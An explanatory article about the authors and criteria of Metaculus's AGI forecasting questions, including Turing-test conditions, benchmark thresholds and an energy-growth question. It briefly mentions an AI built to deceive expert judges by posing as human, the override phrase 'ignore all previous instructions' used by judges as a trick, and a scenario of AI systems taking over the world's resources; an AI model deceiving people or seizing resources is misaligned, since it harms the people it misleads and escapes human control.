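# Matthew Barnett and the Authors of Metaculus's AI Questions

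## Who wrote the questions, and how a Metaculus date question works

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. Users estimate, for example, who will win an election or when humans will land on Mars, and the site combines their answers to each question into one running forecast. Two of its questions are about when "general" artificial intelligence will arrive. The term loosely means a single AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as a person. Journalists and researchers often quote the combined answers as "AI timelines".

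"General AI" is too vague to score, so the question's writer has to replace it with conditions that an outsider could check, such as an exam result or a conversation test. These conditions are called an operationalisation, and the forecast is about them, regardless of the headline. A handful of people chose the conditions for the AI questions. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, wrote the question on "weakly general" AI, which opened in January 2020. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote the harder question on general AI, which opened seven months later, and several related ones.

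### From a draft to an open question

According to Metaculus's FAQ, any logged-in user can propose a question, though Metaculus staff launch many themselves. Proposals go to community moderators, who are volunteers elected by users. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that a sound draft will typically be approved within a week or two, and that a draft that needs work will get comments. An approved question is first marked "upcoming". The public can then read it, but nobody can forecast on it yet, and its wording may still change in response to feedback. While one of Barnett's AI questions was at this stage, another forecaster was working on the draft and asked others to send ideas before the feedback period ended.

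Metaculus's guidelines encourage authors to replace the question they care about with one that somebody can settle. The sharpest test in the guidelines, from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, is whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively if the criteria came true. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test, because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another. "When will general AI arrive?" has the same problem. Metaculus recommends asking about specific, testable things that together cover the theme.

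Moderators also have an approval checklist. In it Metaculus warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, since a public figure under pressure will reach for a vaguer phrase and users will then fight over whether it counts. That makes "When will a company announce general AI?" a poor way out. (The site has run at least one question of this kind anyway, on whether a major laboratory would claim general AI during 2025.)

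Another item on the checklist is whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. This is difficult to get right in AI questions, because "general AI" covers much more than any list of four or five tests. How much the mismatch distorts the forecasts depends on how many people read past the headline, and forecasters disagree about that. Some doubt that everyone has read the criteria, while others think regular users are used to checking where a question's criteria differ from its intent.

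These are the current rules. The AI questions date from 2020 to 2022, so their drafts may have gone through a somewhat different review.

### What the author can and cannot decide

Authors have almost all their influence on a question at the beginning, when they can edit it as a draft or while it awaits review. After that, moderators can edit it until forecasting starts, and Metaculus treats every submission as a suggestion that it may rewrite freely. The person named in the author field therefore proposed the question and probably did most of the thinking, but may not have written every word.

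Once forecasting starts, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question's wording, because people have already made forecasts based on it. Only the site's administrators can make changes at that point. Only they can resolve a question, which means closing it and scoring the forecasts, and the guidelines forbid writing a question so that its author decides how it resolves.

Administrators resolve a question according to its resolution criteria, the written conditions that Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The background text informs forecasters and seldom affects the outcome. A date question resolves to the day the criteria were met, even if the administrators make their decision much later.

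A question can also resolve as "ambiguous" if the facts remain too unclear to decide the answer, or be annulled by the administrators if the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or one of its assumptions proved false. Nobody gets a score in either case. Metaculus had to abandon a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" because researchers define the word in several ways, and questions about "general AI" might have the same problem. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group who decides how the question resolves.

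Because of this division of labour, Barnett could not rewrite his general AI question when he came to think its definition was dated, so he wrote a new one. In a comment under an essay that had borrowed his earlier criteria, he told readers that "this operationalization is out of date" and pointed them to the new question, which uses a more strictly defined conversation test whose judges must be experts on how AI systems fail. Most forecasters stayed with the original, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which had about 1,900 forecasters by December 2026. The replacement, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has drawn about 175.

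### How a date forecast works

A user answers a yes-or-no question with one probability, but answers a date question by drawing a curve over a timeline, high over the dates that seem likely and low over the rest. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. Metaculus's how-to page describes the basic tool as a bell curve with sliders. The user can add up to four more curves, each with its own weight. A user who thinks general AI will come either very soon or only after decades of stagnation can draw two peaks.

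The higher a forecaster's curve is at the date the event happens, the better the forecaster scores. Putting all the probability on one year earns a very good score if that year is right and a bad one if it is wrong, and the best policy is to draw a curve that matches what you believe.

The site then merges the individual curves into a community forecast. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person, leaves out bots by default, and gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. If a question has 1,700 standing forecasts, the most recent 200 carry roughly nine tenths of the total weight, and about 41 people (the square root of 1,700) can shift the result substantially by updating. The forecaster count on the page is therefore a poor guide to how many people's forecasts mostly determine the current number.

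As a second safeguard against stale forecasts, Metaculus by default lets a forecast lapse after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. This has little effect on the AI questions because they run for so long. The weakly general AI question runs from 2020 to 2200, so a forecast on it can stand for 18 years without renewal.

Most readers see only three dates from the community curve. The community median is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The interquartile range runs from the date for a 25% chance to the date for a 75% chance.

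In June 2026, Metaculus displayed the forecast for the weakly general AI question as "23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 - Mar 2032)". This means the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria by 11 November 2026 (about five months later), a 50% chance by 23 June 2028, and a 75% chance by March 2032. The remaining 25% covered later dates, some possibly much later.

The range starts about 19 months before the median and ends almost four years after it. Lopsided ranges are common in forecasts of this sort because an event that has not happened yet can come only a little earlier than expected but much later. The summary "Metaculus says 2028" leaves out the range and sounds like a prediction for that year, although the crowd gave even odds that the event would happen after June 2028.

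The range also does not show why the crowd is uncertain. The quartiles can be similar whether every forecaster is unsure in about the same way, or half are confident of 2027 and the other half of 2035. The crowd is also self-selected. Metaculus lists effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, among its main subject areas, and the two communities overlap heavily. Most of the leading forecasters know the arguments about AI well, which probably helps them but does not make them a cross-section of expert opinion.

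On the same June page, the forecast for the general AI question was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. This was more than four and a half years later than the median for the weak version. Both forecasts concern the same technology and probably come from many of the same people, so most of the gap must come from differences in the conditions Aguirre and Barnett wrote.

### Who wrote which question

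Each question page has an author field. The table gives the listed authors of the four questions that matter most here.

| Question | Form of answer | Listed author | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Date | Anthony (Anthony Aguirre) | 18 January 2020 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Yes or no | Matthew_Barnett | 3 May 2020 |
| General AI | Date | Matthew_Barnett | 23 August 2020 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Date | Matthew Barnett, by his own statement | 19 July 2022 |

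The second row, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), concerns a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass for human in conversation before 2030. The bettors had already agreed on rules, so Barnett did not have to invent any. He did write his own for the Turing test question in the last row, and he claimed that question as his when he posted its full criteria in the comment about his outdated definition. Other forecasting sites have since borrowed from him. For example, *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, refers readers to a Metaculus Turing test question "by Matthew Barnett" for testing criteria.

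In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, forecasters from the group Samotsvety credit him with another AI question, one that doesn't involve tests of intelligence. The question is in what year world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every prior year.

Aguirre wrote the weakly general AI question, though people sometimes credit it to Barnett. The author field of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) reads "Anthony", and the question opened seven months before Barnett's. The two are easy to confuse because their titles differ only by the word "weakly", Metaculus lists them near each other, and people who quote "the Metaculus AGI forecast" often do not say which they mean. Barnett does not appear to be on record promoting Aguirre's question. He has recommended only his own definitions, and by 2022 he was recommending the stricter Turing test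 over his own general AI question.

### Aguirre and Barnett

Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the weakly general AI question, founded Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and has a long-standing interest in AI risk. Metaculus also describes him as a co-founder of the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs.

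Matthew Barnett wrote his questions as a user of Metaculus. His profile on LessWrong, a forum where he has posted for years about AI forecasting and economics, describes him only as "someone who is interested in learning and doing good". He worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In an article that Epoch published and he shared in April 2025, he argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the whole economy, not from speeding up research. That same month he and two colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work. Neither colleague is listed as the author of any question in the table.

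Barnett's own views are hard to guess from the questions he wrote. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that intelligent life dies out completely this century at around 1%, which he considers very low, though he accepts that others may not. He expects broad automation but is sceptical about how soon robots will matter. When someone wrote that they expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, Barnett replied that he did not expect this, with or without a pause in AI development, and that he was "pretty confident" about it.

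## The weakly general AI question and the dispute over whether it has been met

Aguirre's weakly general AI question requires a single software system to pass a Turing test (a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and explore an Atari game from 1984. In an older copy of the question's text, republished as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), Aguirre describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person.

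By early 2026 some people thought AI had met nearly all of the question's requirements. On 14 February Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, posted that it had met three of the four. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). In March he added that the AI laboratories "could do the funniest thing right now". Smith (2026), in *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, took this to mean that they could meet the last requirement if they cared to. Mollick is probably right about the pronoun test and the SAT, at least for current models, but his claim about the Turing test is much weaker.

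### Pronouns and the SAT

Aguirre asks for a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. In "the vase would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" is the vase. If "tall" is changed to "low", "it" is the cupboard. The reader has to know something about vases and cupboards to tell, because the grammar is the same in both sentences. Aguirre gives the Winogrande set as an example. Its makers filtered out questions that a program could answer from word associations alone, and when they released it in 2019, the best models scored about 79%, against 94% for people.

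GPT-3 seems to have been too early to meet this requirement. OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, both below the required 90%. It would be very surprising if the leading models of late 2026 also fell short, and nobody in the dispute seems to think the pronoun test is keeping the question open.

For the SAT, the system must work only from images of the exam pages and match the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. Summaries of Mollick's argument misstate this threshold as "75%" on the SAT. In January 2020 language models were bad at multi-step mathematics, and most could not read diagrams. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4, but it supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them.

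The harder requirement limited the training data. Older copies of the criteria allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in it, plus other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct. The limit guards against memorisation, but a developer who has trained a model on much of the internet can hardly show that the model meets it. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it very unlikely that any leading model did, and doubted that laboratories would want to reveal their training data.

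Another copy of the criteria, also quoted on that forum, has no such limit. If Metaculus has dropped the limit, the main obstacle to meeting this condition is gone, and anyone who read the question in 2020 and hasn't reread it has a harder version in mind. Early versions also defined "an artificial general intelligence", while other copies define only an "AI system".

### Montezuma's Revenge

In this game an explorer climbs through an underground maze full of traps. The system has to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

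Programs usually learn games by reinforcement learning, which means trying things and repeating whatever earned points. Montezuma's Revenge rarely awards points. In the first room the player earns 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door, but nothing for the ladders and jumps along the way. A program that presses buttons at random will almost always die before it scores.

Before Aguirre wrote the question, one program had already found all 24 rooms. OpenAI's random network distillation (2018), which gives a program a bonus for reaching screens that look unfamiliar, occasionally did so, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. The time limit therefore makes the condition hard. The game runs at 60 frames a second and these programs typically choose an action every fourth frame, so 100 hours allows about 5.4 million choices. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most curiosity-driven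 methods still failed to score at all. The paper's new method made some progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. That progress was far short of finding all 24 rooms, and if those steps are also four frames long, 20 million of them take about 370 hours.

Specialised agents have improved since. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present Wayfarer, an agent that discovers longer skills, such as reaching a region of the game that is hard to get to, and chooses between these skills and single button presses. Among agents that learn from one continuous stream of play, it has the best results on a set of ten especially hard Atari games, and one of its largest gains is on Montezuma's Revenge. But a better score does not by itself show that an agent has explored all 24 rooms. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option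 Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a game-learning agent with a language model, but tests it only in the first room. Its designers also gave the agent five ready-made facts to track, such as whether the player holds the key, which fits badly with Aguirre's requirement of "just visual inputs".

General-purpose models may now have a better chance, because they can look at a key and a locked door and guess what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games.

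That result does not meet Aguirre's condition. Montezuma's Revenge needs well-timed jumps, and large models are slow. But Aguirre asked for the "equivalent" of 100 hours, so presumably an experimenter may pause the game between moves. He also did not rule out models that have read a walkthrough. Somebody could probably meet this condition with a current model, but nobody appears to have published a successful attempt.

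### What counts as "Loebner Silver"

The last condition requires the system to reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would earn a Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest to build a chatbot that could fool a panel of expert judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the contest ended in 2020 without anyone ever winning its grand prize. Developers can therefore no longer test a system by entering it, so people have to argue about what an equivalent test would look like.

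The LessWrong user hold_my_fish revisited the old rules in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023). The 2018 finals had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human. To win silver, a bot needed to fool half the judges. The 2018 bronze medallist, a chatbot called Mitsuku, fell far short of this, which suggests how remote the condition looked in January 2020.

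hold_my_fish considered this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one: a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. On a website where people guess whether they are chatting with a bot, two minutes of unpractised questioning had usually been enough for hold_my_fish to tell. A Loebner finalist faced 100 minutes from experts.

The strongest evidence on Mollick's side is a study of lay judges. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. Over 1,023 games the results were:

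| System | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

If judges could not tell a system from a person, it would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed more human than the actual humans did. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't claim to know much and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

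If Loebner judges were as easy to fool as undergraduates, GPT-4.5 would have the same 73% chance of fooling each of them. It would then fool at least two of the four judges, enough for the silver medal, in about 94% of contests. A perfect imitation, which would leave judges guessing at random, would do so in only 69%.

Metaculus's administrators have ruled out judges of that kind. They read the condition as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", because Loebner judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. In the 2025 study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game had eight messages. The most accurate judges were the few who said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and an expert would presumably start with those methods. A terse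 persona is also easier to keep up for five minutes than for 25.

However, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how much the judge knew about language models, so experts might do less well than hold_my_fish expected. Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert judges, and longer tests, to future work.

A separate objection is that developers train their chatbots to refuse some requests. One forum commenter pointed out that a judge can ask any mainstream chatbot how to make chemical weapons and get a stern lecture, which few people would give. Somebody would have to build a system that doesn't respond this way, and a laboratory has little reason to. Another commenter was willing to bet that less than $100,000 of extra training would bring existing models up to the level of the median human on this test.

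That bet seems reasonable for the models of late 2026. But GPT-4.5 passed an easier test than the one Metaculus requires, and Mollick counted this condition as met too early.

### Four tests, one system

Mollick's list also names three different models, but Aguirre's criteria require a "single unified software system" that can talk about what it is doing, for instance by explaining how it solved an SAT problem or describing its progress during the game. He added this requirement to exclude a bundle of separate programs, one for each test. Wayfarer would fail even if it explored every room, because it only plays games. It is less clear whether a chatbot that wrote and trained its own Atari program would qualify.

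If people disagree about a case like that, the older text has the question's author and "two AI experts chosen in good faith by him" decide by majority vote. Aguirre would have one vote and pick the other two voters, which Metaculus's current guidelines would not allow in a new question. He accepts a credible and confident statement from the developers that their system can do all four, even without a public demonstration. The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities.

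Requiring several conditions delays resolution even when each one looks likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by some date the chances are 0.95 for the pronouns, 0.95 for the SAT, 0.8 for the Turing test and 0.6 for the Atari game. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43, and a forecaster who believes this should put the median after that date. If any system that can handle the Atari game can also do the rest, the chance is 0.6 and the median falls before that date.

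The right figure is probably between the two. Better models tend to be better at most things, but exploring a maze and fooling a suspicious judge have little in common. A developer with a capable system also might not test it or make the statement. If the chance that one would is only four in five, the two figures drop to about 0.35 and 0.48.

Nobody appears to have put one system through all four tests. Anthony Aguirre's question was open in October 2025 and still had a live forecast in June 2026. As of December 2026, there is no sign that Metaculus has resolved it.

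The forecasters were less impressed than Mollick. On 10 March he returned to the subject, citing a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he also passed on a Metaculus finding that its forecasters now expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. They could see the same test results he could. That June their median forecast was two years away, which would be hard to explain if they had agreed that only one old video game remained. They may have doubted the Turing test result, or doubted that any laboratory would bother to attempt the game.

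### Do forecasters answer the criteria?

Another possibility is that many forecasters aren't thinking of the four conditions and are just saying when they expect "AGI". This came up in an Effective Altruism Forum thread when the medians for the weak and full questions were about 2027 and 2032. One participant called these dates "highly unreasonable" given the criteria, citing chatbots' refusals and the SAT training limit. Another replied that both questions were bad, and that nobody could tell whether people were forecasting the conditions or their own idea of AGI.

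The second participant also pointed out that all the tasks are short. A system might pass every one and still be unable to replace an office worker because it can't keep a long job on track. Alternatively, a very powerful system might arrive first and fail the Turing test by refusing to answer. The first participant largely accepted this but didn't think it excused the forecasters, since people on a leading forecasting site ought to read the questions they are forecasting.

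Some forecasters clearly go by the criteria in Aguirre's question. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which cited the question, a trader bet "no" specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause. Others seem to go by the term "weak AGI" alone. One forum user wondered why anybody was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of it in GPT-4.

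It is hard to say which way this habit would move the median. Forecasters who think AGI means replacing most workers will give later dates than the four tests warrant, while those who think chatbots already qualify will give earlier ones.

A report on climate change cited the Metaculus forecast as a date for AGI in the ordinary sense. When a reader objected, the report's author replied that this was surely what the question meant, even if the criteria did not spell it out, and asked whether the report needed changing. The reader thought it did, because forecasters probably give the exact conditions quite a bit of weight, which makes the forecast mainly about those conditions. Anyone using it as a date for AGI has to argue separately that the two are close.

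## Barnett's questions: general AI, a longer Turing test and energy use

Barnett's general AI question is built like Aguirre's, with four tests that a single system has to pass. But Aguirre picked tasks that a typical graduate finds easy, while Barnett asked only that "at least some humans" could do them. Metaculus sets these conditions:

| Condition | What the system must do | Position in December 2026 |
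|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known attempt |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people | No known success |
| Exam | Average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met, subject minimum unclear |
| Programming | Solve at least 90.0% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Probably within reach, no known score |

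This can't be the original wording. The question opened in August 2020 and APPS came out in May 2021, so somebody revised the criteria after forecasting had begun, and the earliest forecasters were answering a somewhat different question.

Barnett's question has the same resolution rules as the older text of Aguirre's question, including a committee that the question's author sits on. Barnett might therefore vote on a definition he has since called out of date.

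### The exam and the programming problems

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPT-3 averaged about 44% on it in 2020. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using 32 attempts to choose each answer. By January 2025 scores above 90% were common, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cited them as a reason to build a harder exam.

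The minimum of 75% in every subject is more of a problem. Researchers who rechecked part of MMLU in 2024 found errors in more than half the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% because the answer key is wrong. Metaculus's administrators seem unlikely to hold the whole question open over this, but the written criteria include no exception for faulty questions.

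APPS contains 10,000 programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with "interview" in the middle. Barnett requires "top-1 strict accuracy", meaning the system submits one program per problem and that program passes every test case. In 2021 the best model the benchmark's creators tested met this standard on fewer than 1% of the interview problems.

Current models very probably do far better, but developers have largely stopped reporting APPS scores. Even a 2022 Metaculus question about the best score on the easiest level, which closed in September 2025, was still unresolved the following June. A laboratory could run the benchmark quickly. But if more than a tenth of the interview problems have faulty test cases, even a perfect programmer would miss the threshold.

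### Two hours of conversation

In the conversation test, the judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. One well-designed demonstration is enough, but the criteria don't specify how many judges the system has to fool. The administrators would have to decide that when somebody ran a test.

Published tests are much shorter. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five minutes, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of their transcripts to test whether language models can judge them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. The players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a bot.

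Wellyanto and colleagues' own game is harder for the machine in one way, because the machine has to imitate a particular person to judges who are that person's friends and colleagues. The judges preferred the machine to a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real person to the machine in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, guessing could easily have produced either result. The rounds were text-only. They lasted ten minutes at most, because judges who had 20 minutes in a pilot study consistently decided within ten.

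Those judges had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and couldn't ask personal questions that would have settled the matter. An expert trying to expose a machine can use the full two hours, asking for a voice message or a photograph and coming back an hour later to check that the story still holds together.

### The model Ferrari

The Ferrari 312 T4 is a Formula One car from 1979. To build a large model of it, a robot has to find each part, work out from the manual where it goes, and fasten it without damaging anything. An early mistake can make a later step impossible.

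Robots can now do parts of this. Carnegie Mellon University describes a 2026 system that designs a brick model from a text prompt and builds it, working unaided for over 30 minutes and placing more than 100 components with sub-millimetre precision. However, it plans its own construction from standard bricks and doesn't have to follow someone else's manual. In Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too*, a robot looks at a small Lego structure built by a person and copies it without task-specific programming.

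In *AssemblyBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that uses a manual and the parts' 3D shapes to predict the order of assembly and the path of each part. Their 2,789 industrial objects are synthetic, so this is still some way from a robot assembling a car from physical parts.

Nobody appears to have combined these abilities in a robot that can build the Ferrari. The same system would also have to pass the other three tests and be able to report its progress as it worked. In a 2023 discussion of his essay *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett said he had added about four years to his forecast for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) because he expected robotics to progress slowly.

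Some people think even these four tests are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could pass them all. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that its author would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though only seven people had traded on it.

### "Barnettian AGI" and its replacement

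Barnett's dissatisfaction with the question became public when the LessWrong user Yitz wrote *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*. Yitz wanted people to stop arguing about "AGI" without saying what they meant, and proposed a list of testable definitions, each with its own name. Yitz called Aguirre's four conditions "Anthonion AGI" and Barnett's "Barnettian AGI". The list also included "Truck AGI", for a system that can drive a truck across the United States.

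Barnett wrote under this essay that his definition was out of date. He described the new one as "more thorough, and clearer", but didn't say which parts of the old one were out of date. The fixed benchmarks are one likely reason, since developers were quickly improving their scores and a good score no longer seemed such strong evidence of general ability. The old conversation test also had no pass mark.

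His new definition relies on conversation alone. An expert judge can ask about virology or programming and make up new questions, so a long enough conversation can cover most of what the exams did. According to the background text that Manifold quotes, such a test should be extremely difficult for an AI that lacks common sense, wide knowledge, skill at deception or the ability to reason at least as well as people. The definition doesn't require physical skill, so an AI that couldn't assemble anything might still qualify.

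The test may use any format and media, provided that the participants can communicate in natural language. The AI has instructions to pretend to be human, and the test must be:

- long, with the AI communicating with the judges for at least two consecutive hours;
- informed, with judges and human participants who are all experts on current AI and the ways it fails;
- adversarial, with judges who try their best to unmask the AI and human participants who try their best to show that they are human.

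The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The question resolves on the date of the first credible document reporting a pass. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed, and try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

### Five humans and one AI

Barnett illustrates the pass rule with five humans and one AI. A fifth of five is one, so the AI needs half the judges to rate it above at least one human. If each judge only names the most likely impostor, the AI passes when at least half of them name a human.

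A judge who can't tell the participants apart will name the AI one time in six, or about 17% of the time. The AI passes even if 50% of the judges name it, three times the chance rate. If 40% of the judges have identified the AI and the other 60% are guessing, one in six of the guessers will also name it. That brings the total to 50%, so the AI still passes.

An AI that imitated people perfectly, leaving four judges to guess at random, would therefore pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner silver rule. An AI would also pass if half the judges found the same person less convincing than the AI, however well the other four people did.

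This leniency depends on the number of humans, which Barnett did not specify. With only one human, beating 20% of the humans means beating that person, so the AI has to persuade half the judges, the same share it would get if they guessed at random.

The conditions make the test much harder than the pass mark suggests. Every human participant knows what current AI systems do badly and can make a point of doing it well. If the AI has one reliable giveaway, nearly all the judges will find it within two hours, and the AI will fail even though it needs to fool only half of them. It also has to hide what it does too well, such as answering hard questions instantly.

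One commenter on Yitz's post wanted tests of more than two hours, with judges who had a good record at spotting machines. Barnett requires judges to have expertise in AI but no such record. His test would still need a panel of experts and a system built to pose as human for two hours, and nobody appears to have arranged this. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) repeats two older complaints about Turing tests, that they are hard to standardise and limited as a measure of general intelligence. Barnett's definitions do more to standardise the test than to improve it as a measure of general intelligence.

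### Thirty per cent more energy in a year

In Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*, Barnett asks for the first year in which the world uses more than 130% of the energy it used in any earlier year, which requires no test of ability. Because the comparison is with every earlier year, the question would stay open if energy use fell by a quarter in a depression and then rose by a third, since that would only return it to its earlier level.

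The world used 178,899 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, according to the Our World in Data figure cited in Manifold's *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?*. A 30% increase would add almost 54,000 terawatt-hours in one year. The International Energy Agency put actual growth at 2.2% in 2024, up from an average of 1.3% over the previous decade. At 2.2% a year, a 30% increase would take about 12 years.

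Ordinary growth seems unlikely to produce such a jump, so the question would detect an AI that was rapidly building factories, power stations and more computers. It doesn't depend on whether the AI can pass for human, or is willing to try. It also covers a case that economic statistics might miss, in which AI systems take over the world's resources and human economic output collapses while energy use soars.

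The jump could also come before AI can do everything people do. In the 2023 discussion of his essay, Barnett said that transformative AI requires less than full automation, and that automating the bottlenecks in building more chip factories might be enough.

But AI could change most people's lives without energy use rising 30% in any one year. It might make existing industries more efficient, or create valuable software and entertainment that need little power. Early general AI might also be expensive and good at only some jobs, and take years or decades to make the physical economy grow that fast. An AI disaster that killed people without an industrial boom wouldn't meet the question's threshold either.

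Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) gave a median of about 425,000 terawatt-hours, nearly two and a half times the 2022 level. Spread evenly over five years, that increase comes to less than 20% a year. Energy use could therefore grow this much without ever meeting Barnett's condition, unless much of the growth came in a single year.

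In December 2024 the median answer to the energy question was 2082, with an interquartile range from 2040 to 2196. Only 39 people had made forecasts, so the exact year means little. But it is decades later than the site's dates for general AI, so many of these forecasters evidently don't expect general AI to lead quickly to the energy milestone.

### Questions taken from other people's bets

Barnett also turned existing wagers into questions, including the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Under its rules, three judges interview the computer and three humans for two hours each. The computer has to fool at least two of the judges, and its median ranking for humanness has to match or beat that of at least two of the humans. This ranking requirement is stricter than the one in Barnett's own test, where beating one human in five is enough, but the bet doesn't require all the participants to be AI experts.

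In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's question gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass the test before 2030. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* had listed only a 63% chance for the same test in February 2025. The 85% is also hard to reconcile with the October forecast for Barnett's stricter test on the same Metaculus page, which gave a 75% chance that a computer would pass by October 2033.

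Part of the difference may be about whether anyone will hold a test. One Manifold trader thought the organisers of the bet were committed to running one in 2029. The trader expected Kurzweil to lose under a strict reading of the rules, because nobody would train an AI to lie that well, but thought one of the two men might concede first.

The blogger Scott Alexander credits Barnett with another set. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022), he describes an offer by the AI critic Gary Marcus to bet against Elon Musk's suggestion that AGI might arrive before 2029. Marcus would lose if AI could do three of five things:

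- answer complicated questions about a novel;
- do the same for a film;
- work as a cook in a kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Alexander writes that Barnett "kindly added all of these to Metaculus". By January 2025 forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of them before 2030, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They put the novel at 99% and the proofs at 90%. Any three tasks are enough, so Marcus could lose even if no robot ever works in a kitchen.

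### Who borrowed the definitions

Manifold's AGI market, which supplies the date for the large clock on the site's AI page, refers to both the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Barnett's question. It uses his definition of "adversarial" word for word, but its criteria are still described as a draft. When one trader raised GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games, another replied that this was "certainly not" a high-quality test. A third expected expert judges and hours of interviews. Barnett's standard was already affecting how these traders read new evidence, though the market had not fully adopted it.

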